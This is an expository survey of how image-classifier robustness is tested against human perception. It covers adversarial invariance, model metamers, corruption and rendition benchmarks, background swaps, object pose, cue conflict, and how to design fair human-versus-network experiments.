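Efforts to make networks more robust can increase excessive invariance. In a typical adversarial example, a change too small for people to notice makes a network switch its answer. Engineers defend against this by training networks to give the same answer for every change up to some size ε. Tramèr and colleagues looked within that limit for changes that people do notice. In one example, altering 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5.

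Their program took a digit, found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the first to look more like the second. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and no pixel could change by more than ε. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed in with ordinary ones. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At ε = 0.4, the program changed the digit people saw in 37 of 100 cases. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand under the same limit, and 88% of those edits succeeded.

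One defended network had a mathematical proof that it would keep the correct test-set label for at least 87% of digits under any change up to ε = 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits, its answers matched the inherited labels 96% of the time and people's labels 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, its answers matched people's labels only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but the agreement it guarantees is with the original label, even when people no longer accept that label for the altered picture.

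Other defended networks had the same fault. Among the digits that the program had successfully changed at ε = 0.4, an undefended network agreed with people on 51%, while five defended networks agreed on 8% to 27%. Some of those defences were designed for other kinds of change, but when the researchers trained a series of networks against increasing values of ε, agreement with people fell. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training helped, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

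Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that always placed pictures of the same category closer together than pictures of different categories would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a measure could classify each picture by giving it the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. This limit also applies to visual change (Δv). A Δv threshold estimated for blur applies only to blur, and replacing a zebra with a donkey could produce a Δv well below it.

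The digit experiments used MNIST, a simple dataset, because at the time it was the only vision task on which networks could withstand large changes. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple can change the image as much, measured over all pixels, as adding noise that people cannot see.

The altered digit's new label also needs checking. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a forerunner of the digit study, assumes that small rotations and shifts are less likely than pixel changes to alter what people see. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that the earlier algorithm does not determine the new labels correctly, and uses human labels instead. With those labels, training a network on both kinds of adversarial example at once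 made it fairly robust to both.

### Pictures that a network cannot tell apart

Small changes to existing pictures reveal only some of a network's invariances. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, searched more widely for what they call identically represented inputs: different pictures that produce nearly the same numbers in a chosen layer of the network. The search starts from random noise x₀ and adjusts the pixels to reduce

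‖g(x_t) − g(x)‖ ÷ ‖g(x_t)‖ + λR(x)

where x_t is the target photograph and g(x) is the network's representation of the current picture. The optional term R steers the search towards pictures of a particular kind, and λ sets its weight. To the network, the finished picture is almost the same as the target. The researchers then ask whether it looks more like the target or the starting noise. The alignment ratio is

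pictures that look closer to the target ÷ all pictures generated

Three online workers judged 100 pictures per network, all generated without the steering term. For ImageNet networks with ordinary training, the ratio was 5% for ResNet-50 and 0% for ResNet-18 and VGG16, another CNN. With adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training pictures, the ratios rose to 99.5% for ResNet-50, 93% for ResNet-18 and 95.5% for VGG16. On CIFAR-10, however, VGG16 with adversarial training reached only 39%.

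The steering term can change the result considerably. To compare versions cheaply, Nanda and colleagues replaced the workers with LPIPS, an automated measure of visual similarity. The LPIPS score for ordinary ResNet-50 rose from 0% to 16% when the search favoured smooth, natural-looking pictures. The score for adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell from 51% to 14% when the search favoured pictures unlike the target, partly because LPIPS both guided that search and graded its results. LPIPS also gave 54% on the pictures for which the workers' ratio was 99.5%, so it is better at separating ordinary from adversarially trained networks than at estimating how people would answer.

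Whether a picture looks closer to a photograph than to random noise is a weak test of recognition, because a picture can pass on its colours and layout even when nobody can name the object. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) asked people to name the object. In colour vision, metamers are mixtures of light that differ physically but look identical. A model metamer is a picture or sound that produces the same activity as a natural one at a chosen stage of a network. Feather and colleagues also generated their metamers from noise. They kept one only if the activity it produced matched the original's far more closely than random pairs matched each other, and the network gave both the same category.

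People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For all ten standard vision networks, metamers from early stages were easy to recognise, but recognition fell towards chance at the latest stages, where many looked like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without category labels and for networks trained on restyled pictures to make them rely less on texture. Adversarial training made late-stage metamers easier to recognise, but still not as easy as natural pictures. These results are compatible with the near-perfect ratios that Nanda and colleagues found, since naming an object is harder than judging which of two pictures is closer.

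Across 26 vision models, accuracy on ImageNet-C, which tests robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur, did not correlate significantly with how well people recognised the final-stage metamers (ρ = −0.16). A network can therefore perform well on changes that leave people's answers the same, yet fail to detect changes that make the object unrecognisable to them.

Perhaps people also have private metamers that would look like nonsense to anyone else. Feather and colleagues cannot rule this out, because generating a person's metamers would require access to the brain's internal responses. They argue that recognition does not seem to require private invariances, since changes to training and design reduced them in the networks. Other networks also usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) have begun to measure human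 metamers directly by altering a photograph step by step until a person can just tell it from the original. Looking the same is a stricter test than belonging to the same category, because a person can tell a greyscale zebra from a coloured one and still call both zebras.

Passing a metamer test proves little by itself. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that just copied its input would pass, because its only metamer for a picture is the picture itself. Nanda and colleagues likewise describe their test as necessary but not sufficient for alignment.

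### The criterion for human agreement

To claim that a model agrees with people about a changed picture, researchers need people's answers to that picture. The label inherited from the original picture can replace those answers only if someone has measured how well people recognize objects under the same kind of alteration, at the same severity, with similar images, categories and viewing time. Even then, the label supports only claims about average accuracy. Testing whether people and a model fail on the same pictures requires human answers to each one. Evidence that the label can be recovered from the changed picture supports a different claim, that a better model could find it.

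The zebra picture blurred with σ = 4 pixels shows why the choice matters. A model that detects the faint stripes and classifies the picture as a zebra is correct by the label inherited from the original, and the blurred picture still contains enough information to recover that label. If people call the same picture a horse, the model disagrees with them but is more accurate by the inherited label.

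## Which conditions can be varied without changing the object?

Experimenters alter pictures in six main ways. They degrade the pixels, redraw the object in another style, swap the background, change the viewpoint or the light, cover part of the object, or add noise computed to fool a particular network. People can give the same answer after any of these alterations, though most alterations will change their answers if taken far enough. Each alteration disrupts different visual cues, so a network that is accurate under one may fail under another.

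### Degraded pixels

Noise, blur, lower contrast and compression are the easiest changes to make, because a short program can apply them to any photograph. They leave the object's pose, background and place in the frame unchanged. They mostly degrade fine detail, which blur averages away and noise obscures. Frequency filters remove detail by scale. A high-pass filter keeps edges and fine texture and removes broad patches of light and dark, the opposite of the low-pass filter in the mammogram study.

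The standard collection of degraded pictures is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built it by applying 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs:

| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
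| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a frosted window, a moving camera, a camera rushing forward |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Falling snow, ice on the lens, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Flat or harsh lighting, stretched patches, an enlarged small image, file compression |

Each type of corruption has five severities, which makes 75 versions of every photograph, or 3.75 million pictures. The program adds random variation where it can, so no two photographs get the same fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the results as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. They discourage training on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how networks cope with new ones. The severities are not matched across types. In *SwordBench*, Gaussian noise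 visibly lowers CLIP's accuracy from the third severity, but shot noise only from the fourth.

To score a network f on a corruption c, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates E at the five severities s and divide by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) ÷ Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 types. ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean photographs (23.9% against 43.5%), but its mean corruption error was 76.7%, an advantage of only about 23% over AlexNet. Its corruption error ranged from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass.

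Hendrycks and Dietterich state that snow, blur and pixelation do not confuse people, but they report no human scores to support this.

### Style and rendition

Changing the style of a picture removes natural surface texture, and often natural colour, but keeps much of the object's shape. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, converted 160 photographs of objects to greyscale images, black silhouettes and line drawings of their edges. People and CNNs recognised the greyscale objects about as well as the coloured ones. The CNNs did much worse than people on silhouettes, and worse still on edges.

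Style transfer replaces the texture instead. A network repaints a photograph with the colours and brushwork of another picture while keeping the photograph's layout. Geirhos and colleagues restyled all of ImageNet this way, using paintings chosen at random from a set of 79,434. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs had the right category among its top five guesses for 92.9% of them but only 16.4% of restyled ones. A ResNet-50 trained on the restyled pictures reached 79.0% on them, which shows that they still contained much of the information about the category.

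People also make renditions by hand. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a collection of 30,000 drawings, toys, sculptures, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories. ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of photographs from these categories and 63.9% of the renditions. Crowd workers and then graduate students checked that each picture showed its category, so the labels have more human support than ImageNet-C's. But they were confirming a suggested name, which is easier than naming the object unprompted. A cartoon lighthouse also differs from a photographed one in shape, pose and background, so the missing texture may explain only part of the gap.

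Renditions were new to ResNet-50 because ImageNet's makers told annotators to leave out paintings and drawings. They may not be new to other networks. Training first on about a billion Instagram images cut a larger network's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Instagram contains a lot of artwork, so Hendrycks and colleagues could not tell whether images like those in ImageNet-R were new to that network.

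### Backgrounds

To swap a background, a program first has to cut out the object. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with an existing algorithm, GrabCut, and pasted each object onto a background from another photograph. Their test set, ImageNet-9, has nine broad categories such as dog, bird and fish. In one version the new background comes from a photograph in the same category, and in another it comes from a photograph in a randomly chosen category. The object's pixels are the same in both versions, and the random background carries no information about the object's category.

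ResNet-50 correctly classified 96.2% of the original photographs, 82.3% of the versions with a same-category background and 76.3% of those with a random one. The background's category therefore accounts for six points of the roughly 20-point drop. The other 14 or so were lost even when the background came from the right category, perhaps because pasting leaves visible traces or because objects and scenes no longer fit together. For other networks trained on ImageNet, the effect of the background's category was as large as 14 points.

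Average scores don't show how badly a particular background can mislead a network. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network name the background's category instead of the object's. They searched through many backgrounds, so this is a worst case. They report no human scores for these pictures.

Researchers still use the pairs. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) keeps a pair only if the object is in the same place in both pictures, and repeats the comparison with the natural background removed to check whether the results depend on one particular replacement. Image generators, which *VisAlign* used for its zebra in the street, can also change the scene, but with less control.

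### Viewpoint and light

Turning an object changes its outline and hides some of its parts. A simple filter cannot imitate this, so researchers have to take new photographs or render a three-dimensional model. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) hired online workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. Each worker chose an object from a list of ten and took it to an assigned room (a kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom). An animated box on the worker's phone turned to show the required pose. The worker turned the object to match the box and photographed it from above, from the side or at 45 degrees.

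Barbu and colleagues' system chose the room, the viewpoint and one of 50 rotations at random for each photograph, so that none of them would reliably indicate the object's category. There are 600 combinations, but each category has only about 160 photographs, too few to cover them all, and workers could match a pose only to within about 20 degrees. Workers saw no example photographs, because examples might have steered them towards typical-looking objects. They submitted 95,824 photographs, almost a quarter of which were of screens, and Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000.

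ObjectNet has 313 categories, and 113 of them are also in ImageNet. Six networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet's photographs of these shared categories than on ImageNet's. People answered correctly about 95% of the time, but that figure is preliminary. It comes from seven annotators who were asked which objects were present in a scene, a looser task than picking one category.

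Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the three conditions they randomised. For ResNet-152, they report gaps between the best and worst settings of 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. However, they ranked the settings separately for each category before averaging, so a background could rank as best by chance. With about 40 photographs per background and an accuracy of 29%, chance alone could produce a gap of more than ten points between the best and worst backgrounds. The reported gap is therefore weak evidence that background affects accuracy, and ImageNet-9's matched pairs isolate that effect better.

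*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticises giving the networks whole cluttered scenes instead of the object cropped to its bounding box, because this mixes recognising an object with finding it. There were also doubts about some of the labels, but Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, note that a substantial drop in accuracy remains after allowing for those doubts. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) describes ObjectNet as more cluttered than ImageNet but still calls it a great test of models in realistic conditions.

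Rendering gives tighter control than photography. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) rotates 3D object models about three axes on a plain grey background, and can also turn the background while the object stays still. *Objaverse* (2022) renders each object from 12 random orientations and reports that CLIP models do much worse from unusual angles.

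These collections test lighting less well. ImageNet-C's brightness corruption changes pixel values without moving the shadows and highlights, as a real change of light would. Of the 15 corruptions, brightness reduced ResNet-50's accuracy the least. ObjectNet does not control lighting either, though this was planned for later versions.

### Occlusion

Occlusion hides part of the object behind something else. A program can imitate it by deleting a rectangle from the picture and leaving the rest unchanged. Whether the object is still recognizable depends on which parts are hidden. A zebra with its legs hidden is still easy to name, but one that shows only an ear may not be.

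Hendrycks and colleagues used real photographs of clothing, labeled by how much of each garment was hidden. They trained ResNet-50 on moderately hidden garments and tested it on garments that were hidden more or less than that. They measured mean average precision, which suits pictures with several correct labels and has a maximum of 100. The score fell from 77.6 on moderately hidden garments to 41.2 on heavily hidden ones and 51.5 on barely hidden ones, though the barely hidden ones should have been easier to see. Randomly deleting rectangles from the training images raised the score on heavily hidden garments by only 1.4 points.

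The test sets probably differ in more than the amount of occlusion. In the same experiment, a moderate zoom cut the score to 48.7 and a large one only to 73.3, which is hard to explain by zoom alone. Using different garments in each set could produce this pattern. Deleting rectangles from a single set of photographs would vary the occlusion while keeping the garments the same.

### Noise computed to fool a network

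The noise in ImageNet-C ignores the network it is testing. Adversarial noise is computed from the network itself. Hendrycks and Dietterich express the difference as an average case and a worst case, where x is a picture, y its label and f the network's answer:

average case: the mean over corruptions c of P(f(c(x)) = y)

worst case: the minimum over changes δ smaller than b of P(f(x + δ) = y)

To find a bad δ, a program works out which way to change each pixel to increase the network's error. It takes a small step in that direction, reduces any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. Taori and colleagues used limits of half a level and two levels on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Changes that small don't remove anything people use to recognise the object. Much larger changes can alter what people see, as they did with Tramèr and colleagues' handwritten digits.

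Training a classifier to resist this noise can lower its accuracy on clean photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained to resist changes of up to four levels. It misclassified 25.1% of clean photographs from the 200 categories in ImageNet-R, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version. It also made more errors on renditions, but the gap between the two error rates shrank from 56.0 to 43.5 points because errors on photographs rose more.

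### Cue conflict: two objects in one picture

Style transfer can give an object the texture of a second object instead of a painting's brushwork. Geirhos and colleagues made the 1,280 pictures of this kind that came up earlier, such as the cat with an elephant's skin, by combining their 160 object photographs with 48 pictures of textures. People and networks chose from 16 categories, and the instructions told people that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers then calculated how often each observer went by shape:

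shape share = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet are strongly biased towards texture. A substantial fraction of the pictures were hard for both people and networks.

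Whether these pictures preserve the object's identity is disputed. Judged by what people call it, the cat with an elephant's skin is a cat. But the skin is evidence of an elephant, and training on ordinary photographs did not teach the network whether to follow shape or texture when the two conflict. If it answers "elephant", it has a different preference from people, which is not the same kind of failure as misnaming a slightly blurred cat.

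The finding, published in 2019, became very influential, often as a claim about CNNs in general. The original experiments gave a reason for caution about that claim, because training ResNet-50 on restyled pictures raised its shape share from 22% to 81%. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the pictures and the procedure. The texture images also contained colour and small pieces of shape. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which strengthened the texture cue. People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

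Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They took 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the patches. A 6 by 6 grid, with patches about 37 pixels wide, disrupted local shape too. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges reduced texture, and greyscale removed colour. Twenty people classified the pictures by choosing from written category names, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

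The table gives accuracy on the original photographs and the percentage of that accuracy each observer kept after each change.

| Observer | Original accuracy | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 95.4 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
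| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 94.0 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 92.9 | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP (with a ViT) | 93.6 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 lost by far the most accuracy when the small patches were shuffled. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each patch intact, so a network that relied on texture alone should have lost much less. With modern training, the same architecture kept more than twice as much accuracy. CLIP came closest to people on every measure except colour removal, where it was closest only among the models shown here.

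The evidence against reliance on texture is less complete than the title suggests. The smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place by two automated measures, yet the standard ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy, while people lost 2%. Shuffling also creates false edges where patches meet. Most of the photographs were those a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, which may have favoured that architecture. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their filters leave some of each cue behind and can add artefacts, and that some training methods resemble the shuffling.

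Part of the dispute is over what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture packed with bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and treat the shapes of parts as local shape, so some of what Geirhos and colleagues called texture would be local shape under their definition. The Geirhos experiment still shows which cue those networks followed when shape and texture disagreed, but not that they depended mainly on texture in ordinary photographs. Texture is also the right cue for some tasks. Networks trained on satellite images depended on it more than networks trained on everyday photographs, which makes sense when the categories include fields and residential areas.

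### Altered photographs and new ones

When experimenters alter a photograph, they know exactly what changed and can compare a network's answers before and after. New photographs contain changes that nobody knows how to program, such as how a pharmacy's appearance differs between countries. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network to recognise types of business from shopfronts in North America. Its error rate rose only from 27.2% to 28.6% on pictures from an older camera, but it reached 56.7% in France, where the buildings and shop designs look different. Training on artificially altered pictures hardly helped.

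Researchers disagree about whether results on altered photographs predict results on new ones. Taori and colleagues compared 204 networks. Better networks tend to do better on every test, so they first estimated the accuracy β that a network should reach on new photographs, given its accuracy on ImageNet, and counted only the surplus:

ρ(f) = accuracy on new photographs − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

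For ImageNetV2, a second test set collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure, this surplus correlated only weakly with robustness to corruptions (r = 0.24) and not at all with robustness to adversarial noise (r = −0.05). Hendrycks and colleagues responded by testing classifiers on 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs, and training on images altered in varied ways helped on ImageNet-R too.

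The two findings are compatible if robustness carries over only when the synthetic and natural changes affect similar cues. Artificial blur resembles real blur, and restyled pictures resemble paintings. ImageNetV2 has no obvious counterpart among the corruptions, since it consists of additional ordinary photographs. Taori and colleagues also found that some corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted results on new photographs better than others.

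New photographs also have drawbacks. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) says researchers often use synthetic corruptions instead because of the cost of new photographs. At about 1.5 minutes per photograph, ObjectNet's workers would have spent some 2,400 hours, and about half of their submissions were unusable. The way people select photographs can also distort a test. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 was 11 to 14% lower than on ImageNet, but a later analysis, cited by Hendrycks and colleagues, put the drop at 3.6% after correcting for biases in how the pictures were chosen. ImageNet-A's difficulty was partly specific to the network used to select its photographs. It contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on it rose very quickly among networks slightly better than ResNet-50.

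## How are people and models given the same test?

A person and a network never take quite the same test. ImageNet-trained networks choose among 1,000 categories, more than a hundred of which are breeds of dog, while most people would just answer "dog". A typical network also processes each picture only once, while a person can keep looking. Experimenters have to remove or allow for these differences, and how they do so can change whether people or networks appear to see better.

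### Sixteen categories instead of a thousand

Later studies have reused the forced-choice test from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018). For every picture, people choose one of 16 everyday categories: airplane, bear, bicycle, bird, boat, bottle, car, cat, chair, clock, dog, elephant, keyboard, knife, oven or truck. They click on an icon and guess if they are unsure, and a random guess is right 6.25% of the time. Forced choice means that people, like an ordinary classifier, can't skip hard pictures, but their answers don't show when they had no idea what they were looking at.

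The 16 categories cover 227 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. To convert a network's output to these categories, the experimenters ignore the probabilities for the other 773 classes and combine those that belong to the same category. In the 2018 experiments, they added the probabilities. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, averaged them instead.

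The two methods can give different answers. Suppose "dog" covers 100 breeds and "elephant" covers two species. A network shown a blurred elephant might give each dog breed a probability of 0.004 and the two elephant species 0.20 and 0.10.

| | Dog | Elephant | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 × 0.004 = 0.40 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 | Dog |
| Average | 0.40 ÷ 100 = 0.004 | 0.30 ÷ 2 = 0.15 | Elephant |

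Averaging corrects for how often the network met each category in training. ImageNet has roughly the same number of photographs for each subcategory, so in this example the network saw 50 times as many dogs as elephants. In the test, the 16 categories are equally common. If category c has n subcategories, Bayes' rule gives

P(c | picture) in the test ∝ P(c | picture) in training × (1/16) ÷ (n/1000)

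The training probability is the sum over the subcategories. Dividing it by n gives the average, apart from a constant that is the same for every category.

This correction relies on the network's probabilities being sensible, which they often aren't for badly distorted pictures. In the 2018 experiments, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every picture with strong noise. Under some distortions, the networks became more certain again as the pictures got worse.

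Another option is to retrain the network's last layer to choose among the 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues decided against this in 2021 because retraining involves choices that could bias the comparison. In ShuffleNet, a small CNN, the last layer contains more than half of the network's adjustable numbers.

### A flash and a mask

In the 2018 experiments, people saw a small square for 300 milliseconds, the picture for 200 and a noise pattern for another 200. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. The noise pattern, called a mask, cuts short the processing of the picture by giving the visual system something new to process. Hu and colleagues used a mask for the same purpose in their car experiment.

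The experiments limited how long people saw each image because the networks being tested were feedforward, meaning that information passes through their layers once, in one direction. The brain also has many connections from later stages back to earlier ones, so it can reprocess what it has seen. Flashing an image and then showing a mask limits this feedback and leaves mostly the fast recognition that happens before the eyes move.

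A 200-millisecond flash probably doesn't exclude feedback altogether. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) cites work suggesting that feedback begins about 80 milliseconds after a picture appears. Geirhos and colleagues also acknowledge that people might do better with more time. A network that beats people in this kind of test has therefore beaten their fast recognition, but may not beat the best they can do. For LAION-C, Li and colleagues let people look for 2.5 seconds.

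### Objects in unusual poses

Ollikka and colleagues measured the effect of viewing time. They took 3D models of 51 objects, such as a canoe and a corkscrew, and rendered each one upright and in 180 random rotations, with no background. A network called EfficientNet then labelled the rotated pictures. For each object, they kept one rotated picture that EfficientNet labelled correctly and one that it mislabelled, except that six objects had no mislabelled pictures. Together with the upright pictures, this made a set of 147 pictures.

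Each question offered two labels, the correct one and a wrong one that EfficientNet had ranked highly. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve saw it for 150. Half a second of flickering coloured noise followed each picture. Both groups then judged the same pictures with no time limit, taking two seconds on average. Nobody saw the same object in two poses.

The researchers gave the test to five image classifiers, including CNNs and ViTs, and to seven VLMs. Six of the VLMs were chatbots and the seventh was SigLIP, a successor to CLIP. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50%.

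| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers (average) | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

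The classifiers scored between 91% and 100% on computer-generated pictures of objects turned by only 10 degrees, so computer generation does not explain their failures. The choice of poses did put them at a disadvantage, because almost half of the rotated pictures were ones that EfficientNet, which is also a network, had got wrong. But on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet got right, the five classifiers still averaged only 80%, while people with unlimited time were almost always right.

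The effect of the wrong labels is harder to account for. EfficientNet supplied those too, and some were unlikely to fool a person. In one question, the choices for a bow tie were "bow tie" and "hammerhead shark". In another, the wrong label for a canoe was "toaster". Someone who could make out very little of the picture might still choose correctly, so people's lead would probably have been smaller with wrong labels that people find confusing.

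The best evidence that time matters is the rise in accuracy from 69.8% at 40 milliseconds to 88.4% at 150, because only the exposure time changed, although the two groups were different people. The further rise to 98.9% without a time limit is harder to interpret because there was also no mask, the two labels were visible from the start, and people had already seen each picture once. Ollikka and colleagues expect that the earlier viewing made a negligible difference because the untimed task was so easy.

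They suggest the brain could use the extra time to gather more evidence from a noisy signal, or to reinterpret the picture using feedback within the visual system. Eye movements and feedback from other brain areas probably start too late to explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds. The five classifiers do a fixed amount of processing, so a longer exposure wouldn't help them.

At 40 milliseconds, people were about as accurate as the classifiers but failed on different pictures. The classifiers averaged 80.0% on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had got right and 54.2% on those it had got wrong, while people's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sets. The classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, but most people got it right. People had more trouble with a jellyfish that has the shape and colour of a lampshade.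 Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people rely more on an object's overall structure and networks more on its details. They base this on selected examples and say that a proper test would change an object's texture and structure independently.

### Performance and competence

A low score can mean that an observer lacks an ability, or that something about the test stopped the observer from using it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers comparing people with machines have neglected this distinction between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does when tested). The distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky.

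Developmental psychologists have long had to separate what a subject knows from what it can physically do. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When researchers showed babies objects that seemed to float in the air, the babies stared at them longer than at supported ones, which suggests that they expected the objects to fall. Removing a physical constraint can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because their vocal tracts cannot produce the sounds, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

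Firestone asks experimenters to do three things before treating a difference in behaviour as a difference in ability: put human-like limits on machines, put machine-like limits on people, and adapt the task to each. People see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, while a network can receive the whole picture equally sharp, so an experimenter could put a human-like limit on the network by blurring the edges of its picture. Flashing a picture for 200 milliseconds puts a machine-like limit on people. Converting a network's 1,000 categories to 16 is one way to adapt the task.

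In the pose experiment, people scored 69.8% at 40 milliseconds but recognised almost all of the rotated objects without a time limit, so the lower score can't mean that they lack the ability. The distinction between performance and ability is harder to apply to a feedforward classifier, because one could call its single pass a limit on either. Firestone acknowledges that the distinction's theoretical status is still debated.

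Performance may also be all that matters for some purposes. Firestone mentions a network that labelled an overturned school bus a "snowplow". An engineer deciding whether to put that network in a car needs to know about this mistake, whatever its cause.

### Laboratory observers and crowd workers

The 2021 experiments tested few people on many pictures. In 12 of the 17 experiments, only four people took part, and each judged at least 1,120 pictures. They sat in a dark room at a fixed distance from a calibrated screen, after an eye test and 320 practice pictures. Geirhos and colleagues prefer this arrangement because it gives precise control over timing and contrast, and because participants aren't multitasking or looking after children during the test. Each person also gives enough answers to be treated as a separate experiment, so the researchers can check whether a result repeats from one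 person to the next.

A handful of people may not represent everyone else, though. The observers in the 2018 experiments were all students aged 19 to 28, and one of them was an author of the paper. Online studies, such as the one by Hu and colleagues, can recruit a wider range of people and cover more pictures. But online workers use different screens at different distances, so a low-contrast picture may be visible to only some of them.

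Some online workers also click without looking. Suppose attentive people get 95% of the pictures right in a 16-category test, and one worker in ten guesses at random on every picture. The average falls to 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 6.25%, or about 86%. A model that scores 90% would then appear to beat people, even though it does worse than attentive people.

Researchers use attention checks to find people who are guessing. These are easy questions, such as a clean photograph of an elephant, mixed in with the others. Researchers discard the answers of anyone who misses too many. If people must get at least four of five checks right, someone who identifies 96% of clean pictures correctly would have about a 98% chance of passing. Someone guessing among 16 categories would have less than a one in 10,000 chance. With only two categories, nearly one guesser in five would pass, so the test would need more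 checks. Checks are also worse at catching someone whose attention wanders for a few pictures.

The checks should use clean pictures, and the researchers should set the pass mark before they see the results. Discarding people for failing on heavily blurred pictures would raise the human score by removing those who found the blur difficult.

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without tiring, while people may tire and perform worse. In the 2021 experiments, people could rest after every 80 pictures. They saw their score at each break and could earn a bonus of up to €15.

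### Chatbots and their prompts

A chatbot needs written instructions, so their wording is part of the test. The prompt lists the categories, so there are no 1,000 probabilities to convert. Ollikka and colleagues asked each chatbot what was in the image, gave the two labels as options A and B, and told it to answer in one or two words. Swapping the options did not change accuracy. When they reworded the question for the 45 pictures that EfficientNet had got wrong, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76% to 78% and Gemini's fell from 95% to 91%. Each change amounts to one or two pictures, but a larger change of wording might matter more.

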